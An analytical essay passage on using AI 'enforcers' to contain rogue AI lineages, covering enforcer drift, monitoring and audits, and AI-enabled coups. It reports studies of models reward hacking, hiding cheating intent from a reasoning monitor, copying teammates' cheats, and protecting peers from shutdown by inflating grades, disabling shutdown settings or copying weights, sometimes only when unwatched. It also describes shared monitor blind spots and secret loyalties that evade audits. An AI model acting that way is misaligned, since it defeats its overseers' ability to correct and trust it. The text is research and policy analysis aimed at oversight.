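Suppose containing a lineage costs $1 billion a year and an attempt to eradicate it costs $20 billion. With an 80% chance of success and a discount rate of 2%, the attempt is worth $40 billion, so people should try. At a discount rate of 10% it is worth only $8 billion. If the chance of success is 30%, it isn't worth the cost at either rate. (These costs are invented, since nobody has run such a campaign.)

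Eradication saves less if re-entry is likely, because people must keep paying for defences afterwards. In an Australian nature reserve that Bomford and O'Brien describe, removing the foxes cost $18,000, and keeping new ones out cost about $16,000 a year. Enforcers would similarly have to keep checking customers and fixing flaws to guard against the next lineage, so eradicating the previous one would save them little.

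The case for eradication is much stronger early in an outbreak. A lineage with ten copies at two cooperative providers has had little time to make backups or spread abroad, and removing every copy may take no more effort than containing it for a few weeks. Once the lineage has reached providers that won't cooperate, or has probably left dormant copies, containment becomes the realistic aim. Enforcers can still try to remove it completely from particular places, such as large data centres, hospitals and power companies, which Dowdle calls elimination, and accept that some copies survive elsewhere.

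A few surviving copies of a rogue AI are tolerable only if they can't do irreversible harm. Conficker's remaining infections were mostly a nuisance, and a small screwworm outbreak kills some animals. If a single AI copy could help make a deadly pathogen, people would also need preventive measures such as screening DNA orders.

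## Would the enforcers stay aligned?

Keeping rogue AI contained for decades means running enforcers for decades. Over that time, people will retrain them, replace them with newer models, copy them and have them work in teams. Any of these steps could gradually change what the enforcers aim at, even if all of them were aligned at the start. This change, called *value drift*, can come from training, from selection, from imitation, or from collusion with the systems that the enforcers police. (People could also misuse enforcers that do exactly as they are told, but then the fault lies with the people.)

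### Training that rewards arrests

Developers train AI systems by scoring their results and adjusting the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. For an enforcer, the easiest result to score is the number of rogue copies it shuts down. Wrongful shutdowns are much harder to count, because some customers never complain and others can't prove that the shutdown was wrong.

Suppose an enforcer gains 1 point for each rogue copy it shuts down and loses 9 points for each honest customer. If the scorers always learned the truth, shutting down a suspect would pay only when the enforcer was more than 90% sure. But suppose they discover only one wrongful shutdown in ten and count the others as successes. The average score for shutting down an honest customer is then

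0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0

so the enforcer loses nothing by shutting down honest customers, and training would favour acting on the slightest suspicion. If reviewers investigated enough cases to find half of the wrongful shutdowns, the average would fall to −4, and the enforcer would need to be 80% sure.

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. An enforcer could do it by planting evidence, or by letting rogue copies multiply, like the cobra breeders in Hendrycks's story. Learning to reward hack may also lead to other kinds of misbehavior. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) found that once a model learned to cheat on its training tasks, it behaved worse on every test of misalignment, including tests for blackmail and sabotaging code. Two publicly released Anthropic models showed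 no misalignment on the same tests, so ordinary training doesn't always have this effect.

Punishing a model for cheating can make the cheating harder to detect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Baker and colleagues used a monitor to read a model's written reasoning. The monitor detected cheating well until the researchers included its output in the training score. Under strong training pressure, the model then kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid its intention. Developers of enforcers therefore need some checks whose results are never used in training.

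MacDiarmid and colleagues found a partial remedy: adding one line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in that setting. They suspect that the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that the added line broke this association. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) objects that a remedy that depends on a prompt's wording doesn't fix the problem. This remedy would also be an odd way to train enforcers, because they would learn that breaking the rules is sometimes acceptable and would have to work out when.

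### Enforcers that multiply

Selection can change a population of enforcers even if nobody retrains them. Suppose an agency runs several versions and gives more servers to the teams that report the most threats. A version that exaggerates threats will then get more copies. If it starts as 1% of all enforcers and grows 10% a month faster than the others, it will make up half of them in about four years. With an advantage of 1% a month, this would take about 38 years. This can happen even if no version is trying to expand and each budget decision looks reasonable.

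The immune system runs this risk whenever it fights an infection. The few immune cells that recognise the invader multiply until they can defeat it, and most of the new cells die when the infection is over. In lymphoma, a cancer of immune cells, the cells keep multiplying when there is nothing to fight, and they can kill the patient.

An agency can copy the healthy part of this process by giving every emergency enforcer an expiry date that only people can extend. It can also base the budget on an estimate of the rogue population made by someone who doesn't run enforcers. Both measures keep the enforcers' reproduction under human control, which is Boudry and Friederich's test for whether an animal is domesticated.

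### Copying a teammate's cheat

Enforcers will also learn from each other while they work, because they need to share case records. Vaid tested what such sharing can do in 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told agents to report a task that they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if its code passed the faulty test anyway, for example by recognising the test's input and returning the wrong answer that the test required. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, in most cases with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

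The table gives some results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that Vaid used most. They come from several experiments with slightly different conditions.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem, working alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
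| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, with the same warning | 20% |

Punishing the culprit did not stop other agents from cheating. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and a third of the agents that read it cheated too. Vaid suggests that agents treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission, and that they also learn how to cheat from the record, because it shows them the only code that passes.

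Agents also cheated without a bad example to follow. In new teams with nothing in the record, 33% cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents read the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated grew from 11% in the first round after the planted agent started to 30% three rounds later, about 40% growth per round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% after three rounds.

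The main lesson for enforcement is about records. If one enforcer shuts down a customer without proper evidence and an automatic system marks the case as closed, every enforcer that consults the file will see a precedent. The timing of warnings matters as well, since they worked well before the system had accepted a cheat and poorly afterwards. So an agency should hold back new methods until someone has checked them, and delete bad cases from the shared file as well as marking them as bad. (Vaid hasn't tested whether deletion works.)

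Other parts of the result may not apply to enforcers. Vaid's agents could not pass honestly, whereas an enforcer can usually gather more evidence or leave a case open. The agents' cheating harmed nobody, but a customer wrongly accused by an enforcer may complain. The habit of cheating also faded quickly. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted later cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

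Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the accepted cheat 84 times, never copied it, and reported the faulty test every time, so developers can build systems that resist this kind of pressure, at least in this setting. There is less evidence from real work. Misconduct seems to have spread among the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that those agents had probably found the message board because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

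### Sparing the suspects

An enforcer could also protect the systems it is supposed to shut down. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave AI models tasks that would lead to another AI agent's shutdown. In some tests, the model had to grade the other agent's work, and a low grade meant shutdown. In others, it had to clear out a server that held the agent's weights. Nobody told the model to protect the agent, but it could read about how the two had worked together before.

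All eight models tested sometimes protected the other agent, at rates of up to 99%. They raised its grades, changed a setting to disable the shutdown, or copied its weights to another server. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some changed the grades only when they thought nobody was watching.

A later replication suggests a more ordinary explanation for this behavior than solidarity among machines. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* confirmed the effect in five models, then replaced the agent facing shutdown with a human employee facing dismissal. Four models protected the human about as often as they had protected the agent. They may simply be reluctant to harm a colleague, but that reluctance would still be dangerous in an enforcer.

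Both studies found that agents with a record of good cooperation received more protection. A rogue copy could exploit this by being a pleasant and helpful customer for months. It could also offer to inform on rival lineages in return for being left alone, which would raise the enforcer's arrest figures. Agencies can make both tactics harder by giving each case to an enforcer that has never dealt with the suspect, and by having a second enforcer review the cases the first one drops.

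In the replication, the smaller models within one family of open models tended to protect their peers more, and small models are the ones an agency would want for cheap mass screening. Some Claude models also refused the task openly, on the grounds that the shutdown was unethical. Open refusal is much less harmful than sabotage, because people can see it and reassign the job. AI systems can also take a suspect's side in milder ways. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack found that their AI assistants gave overly kind accounts of the attackers.

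### When all the monitors miss the same thing

The obvious protection against a bad enforcer is to have others check it. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three monitors misses 10% of cases. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same case only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But suppose a fifth of each monitor's misses, or 2% of all cases, lie in a blind spot that all three share. Then the chance that every one of n monitors misses a case is

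b + (1 − b) × ((m − b) / (1 − b))ⁿ

where m is the share of cases that each monitor misses and b is the shared blind spot.

| Monitors | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a 2% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |

With three monitors, the shared blind spot makes the combined system about 20 times worse than it would be if the monitors failed independently, and adding more monitors of the same kind would barely help. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. The problem would also get worse over time, because nearly all the rogue copies that get through would be in the blind spot, and their descendants could inherit whatever put them there, as in the earlier example of repeated sweeps.

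Real AI monitors' errors seem to overlap more than in this example. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had given. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

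Kohli summarised the overlap with a formula from survey statistics. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ (phi), they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With φ at 0.39, nine judges were worth about 2.2, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. The panel was right 72% of the time, no better than its best member, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%.

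These models are no longer the strongest, and people also disagreed on some of the items. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. As enforcers improve, their remaining mistakes could therefore become more alike.

Shared blind spots are also hard to find by comparing monitors with each other. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that comparing monitors two at a time can't reveal how often all of them fail together. If three monitors each miss 10% of cases and every pair misses 1% together, as independent monitors would, the share that all three miss could still be anywhere from zero to 1%. For fully independent monitors, it would be 0.1%. Looking for contradictions doesn't always help either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points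 out that models with the same consistent false belief never contradict each other or themselves. To find such an error, someone has to know the right answer from another source.

### One design or many?

Enforcers built in different ways should share fewer blind spots, but the benefit depends on how people combine their answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84% of the questions, compared with 91% for the best single model, yet at least one model was right on 98.4%.

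Using a majority vote for detection therefore wastes much of the benefit of diverse designs. An agency would do better to investigate whenever any one design raises an alarm. This produces more false alarms, so it works only if the next check takes few resources or there are few suspects.

Diversity also means more designs to verify. Suppose a team of experts can examine one design thoroughly enough to leave only a 1% chance of a serious hidden flaw. If the team has to divide its time among four designs, the chance might be 5% for each.

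| Arrangement | Chance that flawed designs can carry out a wrongful shutdown |
|---|---|
| One design, acting alone | 1% |
| Four designs, any of which may act alone | 18.5% |
| Four designs, two of which must agree | 1.4% |
| Four designs, three of which must agree | 0.05% |

Using several designs is a good idea if nearly all must agree before acting, but a bad one if each can act alone, because the worst design then sets the level of risk. Requiring three to agree also lets two flawed designs block a justified shutdown, and the chance of that is 1.4% here. The agency could let a single vote pause a machine but still require three to delete one.

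The calculation assumes that flaws arise independently. If there were also a 1% chance of a flaw shared by all four designs, perhaps because they were trained on the same data, the last row would rise from 0.05% to about 1%, and the extra designs would add almost no protection. Ordinary software that checks signatures or spending limits may be a better backup than another language model, because it fails for different reasons.

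### Police in beehives and wasps' nests

People have no long experience with AI police, but other kinds of policing have lasted for millions of years, and none of them depends on the police having good intentions.

Worker honeybees can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, used a genetic marker to identify the mothers of 1,950 eggs and estimated that workers lay about 7% of the male eggs in a hive. Other workers quickly eat these eggs. In a test with planted eggs, half were gone in less than half an hour. Only about one adult male in 1,000 is a worker's son.

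A common explanation of this policing is kinship. A queen honeybee mates with many males, so most of her workers are half-sisters. With ten fathers, a worker's relatedness is 0.25 to the queen's sons, about 0.15 to the sons of other workers and 0.5 to her own. Evolution therefore favours workers that eat each other's eggs but also workers that get away with laying their own, so any bee that polices the others is also a potential offender.

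Kinship can't be the whole explanation. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (Hammond and Keller, 2004) compared 50 species of ants, bees and wasps. In 43 of them, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, so kinship alone would predict that workers produce the males. But in 30 of those 43 species, workers produced under 10% of the males. Hammond and Keller conclude that workers' egg-laying is also limited because a worker that lays eggs does less other work, which harms the whole colony.

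Tree wasps show that policing can work even when some of the police are corrupt. For *Queen and worker policing in the tree wasp Dolichovespula sylvestris* (2005), Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks filmed eight nests, in which workers laid about half of the male eggs. The queen and the workers ate roughly equal numbers of these worker-laid eggs, and 91% were gone within a day. But in five cases, a worker that attacked an egg-layer had just laid an egg herself, so she was removing competition.

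An AI enforcer could similarly wipe out rival lineages while protecting copies of its own. The total number of rogue copies might even fall, so a decline wouldn't prove that the enforcers are honest. The wasps also became more tolerant of eggs that survived the first few hours. They removed 58% of eggs in the first two hours, but only about 4% of four- to six-hour-old eggs over a similar period. A rogue customer with a long clean record could likewise escape scrutiny if enforcers concentrate on new accounts.

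### A parliament of genes

Genes in one animal mostly succeed together, because they all depend on the animal having offspring. But a few genes spread even though they harm the others. In some flies, a gene on the X chromosome kills the sperm that carry a Y chromosome. More of the fly's offspring then inherit the X, but the fly has less sperm and too many daughters, which is bad for most of its other genes.

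The biologist Egbert Leigh suggested that the rest of the genome would usually suppress a selfish gene, like a parliament outvoting a small faction. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, tested the idea with mathematical models. They found that a suppressor spreads if it harms the animal less than the selfish gene does. Weak selfish genes escape suppression because they do less harm than a suppressor would. But a stronger version of a selfish gene usually outcompetes a weaker one, so these genes tend to evolve until they do enough harm for a suppressor to spread.

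If θ (theta) is the fraction of the genome that gains from the distortion, and k is the strength of one unsuppressed selfish gene, the average distortion over a long time is about

k × (θ × rate of new selfish genes) / ((1 − θ) × rate of new suppressors)

where both rates are per gene. If the rates are equal and 4% of the genome gains, the average distortion is about 4% of k. If half of the genome gains, the distortion averages the full k. The size of the genome makes no difference.

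This is a more precise version of Hendrycks's alliance, and it shows that such an alliance can work only if most members lose from the misconduct, suppression takes few resources, and defences appear about as fast as new ways to cheat. The comparison has an important limit, though. A selfish gene can't foresee suppression and so can't avoid provoking it, but a dishonest AI enforcer could work out how much misconduct people would tolerate and stay just below that level.

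Evidence from real genomes broadly fits the models. Biologists have found suppressors in most species that have this kind of selfish X chromosome. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, surveyed 90 strains of fruit fly for defences against another gene complex that kills rival sperm, and concluded that widespread suppressors had stopped its spread. But *Ancient gene drives* describes selfish genes that have persisted, perhaps for hundreds of thousands of years, without being eliminated or taking over completely.

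### Immune systems and their mistakes

The immune system is the closest analogy to the proposed enforcers because it has specialised cells that search for and kill threats. It can fail by missing a threat or by attacking the body it protects.

Cancer is largely a failure of the first kind. Cancer cells descend from the body's own cells, so they look much like healthy ones, and many tumours also use the signals that healthy cells use to hold back an immune attack. Drugs that block these signals have saved many patients, but they can also cause the immune system to attack healthy organs. Enforcers face the same trade-off when they decide how much evidence to require.

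In type 1 diabetes, immune cells destroy the cells that make insulin, although no threat is present. The body has two main protections against such attacks. First, an organ called the thymus exposes new immune cells called T cells to samples of the body's own proteins before releasing them, and most T cells that react strongly die. Second, other immune cells restrain the dangerous T cells that get through. AI developers can copy the first protection by testing each new enforcer on a large collection of innocent customers. They could copy the second by giving some enforcers the sole job of stopping wrongful shutdowns.

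### Exact copies, shared fate and outside audits

AI enforcers have a protection that animals lack. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint from a file of weights, and changing even one number in the file changes the fingerprint. An agency can therefore make sure that a million enforcers are exact copies of the version it approved. This prevents secret retraining and removes most of the variation that selection acts on.

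However, exact copying preserves a bad original as faithfully as a good one. Workers of the Cape honeybee, a South African subspecies, can lay eggs that develop into near-copies of themselves. According to *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies*, descendants of a single worker have been invading the colonies of a neighbouring subspecies since 1990. They replace the queen, and the colony eventually dies. Beekeepers have lost thousands of colonies a year across about 275,000 square kilometres.

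Identical weights don't guarantee identical behaviour. Vaid's agents went from almost never cheating to nearly always cheating because they had read something different, with no change to their weights. So an agency also has to control what its enforcers remember and read. Restarting them often with only brief notes would probably help, as it did in Vaid's test, but they would lose some useful experience. Exact copying best prevents drift, but the copies share every blind spot, so they are more likely to fail for the same reason. A reasonable compromise is to use a few approved designs and copy each one exactly.

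Shared fate is harder to reproduce. A cancer almost always dies with its host, and a beehive full of egg-laying workers raises fewer young. But an AI enforcer may lose nothing if the society it protects collapses, especially if a copy of its weights survives. The company that runs it has more at stake, which is a reason to make the company pay for wrongful shutdowns. An agency could also suspend a whole team when one member breaks the rules. That would give the others a reason to prevent misconduct, but also a reason to hide it. Potter and colleagues' results suggest that some would hide it.

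Outside audits depend less on the enforcers' motives. Auditors can plant cases with known answers, including harmless imitations of rogue AIs and honest customers who look suspicious. If an enforcer handles 300 such cases without a mistake, the auditors can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. But this holds only if the enforcer treats planted cases like real ones. Some of the models in the peer-preservation tests behaved better when they thought people were watching. An agency that keeps replacing the enforcers that fail audits will also gradually select for those that recognise an audit.

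Auditing real cases afterwards avoids this problem, because the enforcer can't know when it acts which cases the auditors will choose. If auditors fully investigate a random 1% of shutdowns, they have a 99% chance of examining at least one of 500 wrongful ones, but if an enforcer betrays its principals in only one shutdown, there is a 99% chance that they won't examine it. Random audits are therefore good at revealing gradual drift, but a single action that could do great and permanent harm has to be checked before the enforcer takes it.

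## Who would control the enforcers, and could they seize power?

If every enforcer follows its instructions perfectly, the main danger is the person or company that gives them. Policing rogue AI would itself give that person or company a great deal of power.

Enforcers need access to customer records, payments and network logs, and a way to pause or wipe other people's machines. Their commander could use the same access to read a newspaper's files, or to switch off an opposition party's servers a week before an election. The shutdown order would look like any other order to clean infected machines. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether the servers were infected, because publishing the evidence would also teach rogue AI how to avoid detection.

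People would also come to depend on the enforcers that protect them. After ten years, a hospital may no longer employ anyone who can remove rogue AI from its servers, so a threat to withdraw protection would be hard to resist. The enforcers' budgets would also be hard to cut, because searches can't rule out a stored backup of a rogue AI. An agency that finds many rogue copies can ask for more money on the grounds that the threat is growing, and it can still ask for more if it finds none, because surviving copies might be hiding.

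### Relying on one company

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, argues in the 2026 Planned Obsolescence post *Could a company overpower nations* that people will have little choice but to depend on AI for protection. Just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, people will need AI to patch the software flaws that AI finds, to detect fraud at AI speed, and perhaps to stop drones that can hunt down anyone. Each country's armed forces would eventually rely on AI to defend against other countries' AI.

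Cotra thinks this would be dangerous even if all these systems were aligned. The leading companies are now within a few months of each other, so their systems can check one another. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a few months' lead could become a huge difference in ability. Nobody else's AI would then be good enough to police the leader's, and people might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

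OpenAI used about 11% of the AI chips running at the end of 2025, more than any other developer in the earlier table. To outweigh everyone else together, it would need to get roughly eight times as much useful work out of each chip as the others do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) says that AI capabilities double roughly every four months. If each doubling meant twice as much work per chip, OpenAI would need a lead of three doublings, or about a year. If progress became ten times as fast, a lead of about five weeks would be enough.

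Cotra's argument depends mainly on how much AI speeds up AI research. The measured effect is still far below tenfold. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. But that is already a large change in a short time, and companies are trying to increase the speedup.

A company that got far enough ahead could supply the police and the army with AI that really answered to its chief executive. Cotra says it would be as if foreign double agents ran the government. The company could also sell nothing and use its best systems to develop weapons. One way to prevent this is to keep several companies level, but Cotra thinks that would be hard to arrange, and a closer race leaves less time for making AI safe. Cotra is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to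 train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Both rules would need outside inspectors.

Compulsory sales would help others keep up with the leader. They would also give the newest hacking skills to any customer with a convincing false identity, including a rogue lineage. A government could reduce this risk by limiting early sales to vetted buyers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but someone would then have to choose the buyers.

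### How obedient AI could help someone take power

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and all of them needed people to carry them out, who could have refused. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power in August 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this protection in three ways.

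The most overt way to seize power is through *singular loyalty*, in which AI systems that replace soldiers or officials answer to one leader. A president who is already commander-in-chief can give respectable reasons for wanting this. A crisis such as a rogue AI outbreak would make it easier to deploy such systems without proper safeguards.

A system with a *secret loyalty* appears to serve its institution but works for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think that person would most likely be an executive at the company that developed the system. The executive could order an obedient AI workforce to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors. Years later, the army might buy one of those successors and begin testing it long after the loyalty was built in.

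*Exclusive access* means a few people can use far more capable AI than anyone else. They might use it to hack into an army's robots or quickly build weapons. They wouldn't need to control most of the armed forces, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else could intervene in time.

Enforcers would make several of these plans easier. An outsider who wants to disable an army's computers has to break into many of them at once, but a commander of enforcers may already have permission to access them. The enforcers would also be skilled hackers, because their job requires it. Closer alignment with their commander would make them more useful for a coup, since few people would attempt one with AI that openly disobeyed them.

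People at AI companies also see less of the work done there. Pistillo and colleagues report that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. The share of the company's AI research led by AI rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, though people still set the overall direction and decide what to release. Pistillo and colleagues mainly fear that a misaligned agent could exploit this lack of oversight, but an executive with a secret plan could exploit it too.

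It is less clear how close anyone is to building such loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that one widely available model systematically consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is much less serious than plotting on someone's behalf. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, think current models lack the intelligence and awareness to plot for someone, but may soon have them.

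Competition could end exclusive access to AI hacking skills. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* expects skills like those of Mythos Preview to reach other companies and eventually open models. But it points out that fewer people would then be needed to disrupt important systems at a critical moment. The spread of these skills would therefore make it easier for many small groups to try to seize power, even though any one group would struggle more to dominate.

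### Guards and police

The Praetorian Guard, which protected Rome's emperors, killed several of them. In AD 41 some of its officers murdered Caligula, and the guard made his uncle Claudius emperor in return for a large payment. In 193 it killed Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder, Didius Julianus. The guard was tiny compared with the legions, but most legions were on distant frontiers. Julianus ruled for about two months, until Septimius Severus arrived with an army, disbanded the guard and recruited a new one from his own soldiers. In Egypt, slave soldiers called Mamluks killed their sultan in 1250 and held power for more than 250 years.

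London's Metropolitan Police, founded in 1829, has never tried anything similar. Its officers mostly carried no guns, and the army was much stronger. A government minister oversaw the force, Parliament could change its powers, and a court could punish an officer who broke the law. Most of the country had separate local forces. Perhaps most importantly, a police chief had little to gain from arresting the prime minister, because nobody would have accepted the chief as a replacement. Rome had no settled rule for choosing an emperor, so the guard's candidate had a reasonable chance of being accepted.

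Civilian control doesn't prevent quieter abuses. J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor from 1924 until his death in 1972. The bureau gathered damaging information about politicians and tried to discredit Martin Luther King. Hoover kept his power without a coup because several presidents thought it safer to keep him. Congress later limited directors to ten-year terms.

The Praetorians sold the throne for their own profit, which perfectly obedient enforcers would not do. But such enforcers also would not refuse an order, as the Alpha unit did. Hoover is the better warning, because the danger would come from the person in charge. If the enforcers already had access to everyone's machines and no other AI could stop them, their position would be closer to that of the Praetorians than to that of the London police.

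One safeguard is to train enforcers to obey the law, so that they could refuse an order to shut down a parliament's servers. They would still be aligned, because an aligned system does what the people entitled to direct it intend, and the law helps decide who is entitled to order what. Davidson and colleagues recommend such training but admit that the law is often unclear, especially in a constitutional crisis when two authorities give opposite orders. A leader could also use AI to find a legal argument that the enforcers would accept. And whenever enforcers refused a lawful but unusual order, a rogue lineage would have more time.

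### What the checks cost

Any check before a shutdown gives the rogue AI time to copy itself. The table shows how much a rogue population would grow during some possible delays if nothing else limited it. The five-day delay comes from a bill in the US Congress, and the other delays are guesses.

| Check before acting | Delay | Lineage that doubles every month | Lineage that doubles every two days | Worm as fast as Code Red |
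|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second agency's AI confirms the evidence | 10 minutes | under 0.1% larger | 0.2% larger | 40% larger |
| A judge approves | 6 hours | 0.6% larger | 9% larger | over 100,000 times larger, or out of machines |
| An appeal ends | 5 days | 12% larger | 5.7 times larger | out of machines |

As with human approval of hunter programs, most of these checks are practical only against a lineage that replicates slowly. If enforcers pause suspect machines first and seek approval only for deletion, much of the burden falls on honest customers, but a second independent check would clear nearly all of them. A ten-minute confirmation is therefore worthwhile in nearly every case.

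#### Several independent enforcers

Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy military AI from several developers, so that no single developer could take over by corrupting its own product. They also suggest that systems from different developers monitor each other. The same arrangement could work for enforcers. One agency's AI would confirm another's evidence before a shutdown, and each could stop the other if it attacked a court or a parliament.

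Machines can do this quickly if they can see the same evidence. But agencies often guard their evidence, and a disagreement that people have to settle could take hours. Sharing evidence also gives a rogue AI more places to steal the enforcers' methods from. The agencies need different suppliers at every level of the supply chain, because if two contractors design their systems with the same company's AI, both systems could inherit the same secret loyalty.

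#### Warrants and narrow mandates

A warrant requires enforcers to convince a judge who doesn't work for their commander. When six hours is too long to wait, the law could let them act first and explain afterwards. American officials can already start some foreign-intelligence wiretaps in an emergency and apply to a special court within seven days. But a court that hears mainly from the government may not restrain it much. Between 1979 and 2012, the special court rejected only 11 of more than 33,900 applications, although it required changes to others. A court for enforcers could have its own AI argue the suspect's side, and the argument might take only minutes.

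Commanders will also want to drop human approval to save time. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for people, so they would finish about five times as fast without the waiting.

A mandate also has to state which systems the enforcers may act against. One example of the difficulty is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), the bill covers a system if it cost more than $100 million to train and, where the operator offers it to others, earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

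Those limits protect small companies, but the bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems not offered to customers. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. The bill also does little about a copy that escapes to a stranger's server, where its developer can't switch it off.

In other ways the mandate is broad. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes the bill's "loss-of-control scenario" as a risky action that the developer didn't intend. That could describe many ordinary faults, so a lot would depend on how the Secretary judged the danger. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) points out that this leaves the decision with the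 administration in office. All three officials serve the same president, so the consultation adds expertise but little independence. At the end of November, the bill was still in committee.

A government could also list systems that enforcers may not disable without a court order, such as those of parliaments, courts, broadcasters and election offices. Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest a similar rule for autonomous weapons, that they never fire on the country's own citizens. But a clever rogue AI would try to hide on the protected machines. Each institution would need its own trusted staff to search its machines, which would be slower than having the enforcers do it.

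#### Audits of whom an AI obeys

Auditing enforcers before they start work delays the use of better models, but it doesn't slow the response to a particular rogue. If capabilities double every four months, a month-long audit leaves enforcers about 16% less capable than the newest models. Incumbents can probably tolerate that gap against a rogue lineage running open models that are months behind. If progress were ten times as fast, a month's delay would leave enforcers less than a fifth as capable as the newest models.

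The most convenient audits don't work well. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of an open model to favour one politician. If a user already held extreme views, the model encouraged violence or sabotage that would help this politician. Otherwise, it behaved normally. The hidden behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it.

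Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of getting the models to reveal the secret, either by questioning them or by having them complete a text. All five failed when the auditor didn't know which politician the model served, even if the auditor knew what triggered the behaviour. When the auditor knew the politician, direct questions revealed the loyalty in 7% to 17% of attempts. Even a 10% success rate would be useful, because 30 attempts would give a 96% chance of at least one success. But when Lamerton and Roger mixed the planted conversations with many more ordinary ones, direct questions revealed the loyalty in at most 3% of attempts.

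Only so many people could plausibly command a secretly loyal police force, so auditors can test the enforcers for loyalty to the president, the agency's director and the supplier's chief executive by name. They will do better still if they can see the training data. In the same study, an AI that rated random samples of the data could pick out planted conversations even when they made up only about 3% of it, though less reliably than at higher shares. A chief executive who controls the data could remove the planted conversations before showing it to auditors, so Davidson and colleagues also want auditors to see the training code and the history of changes to it. Researchers can practise on 56 models that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made with planted hidden behaviours.

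It also matters who does the audit. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that the American bodies that could test for secret loyalties all belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but little reason to look for loyalty to the president. The same branch grants companies contracts and export licences, so a company might guess what officials want without being told. The foundation wants an auditor that answers to Congress. A second auditor could add another round of testing for each new model, unless both worked at the same time.

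#### Expiry dates

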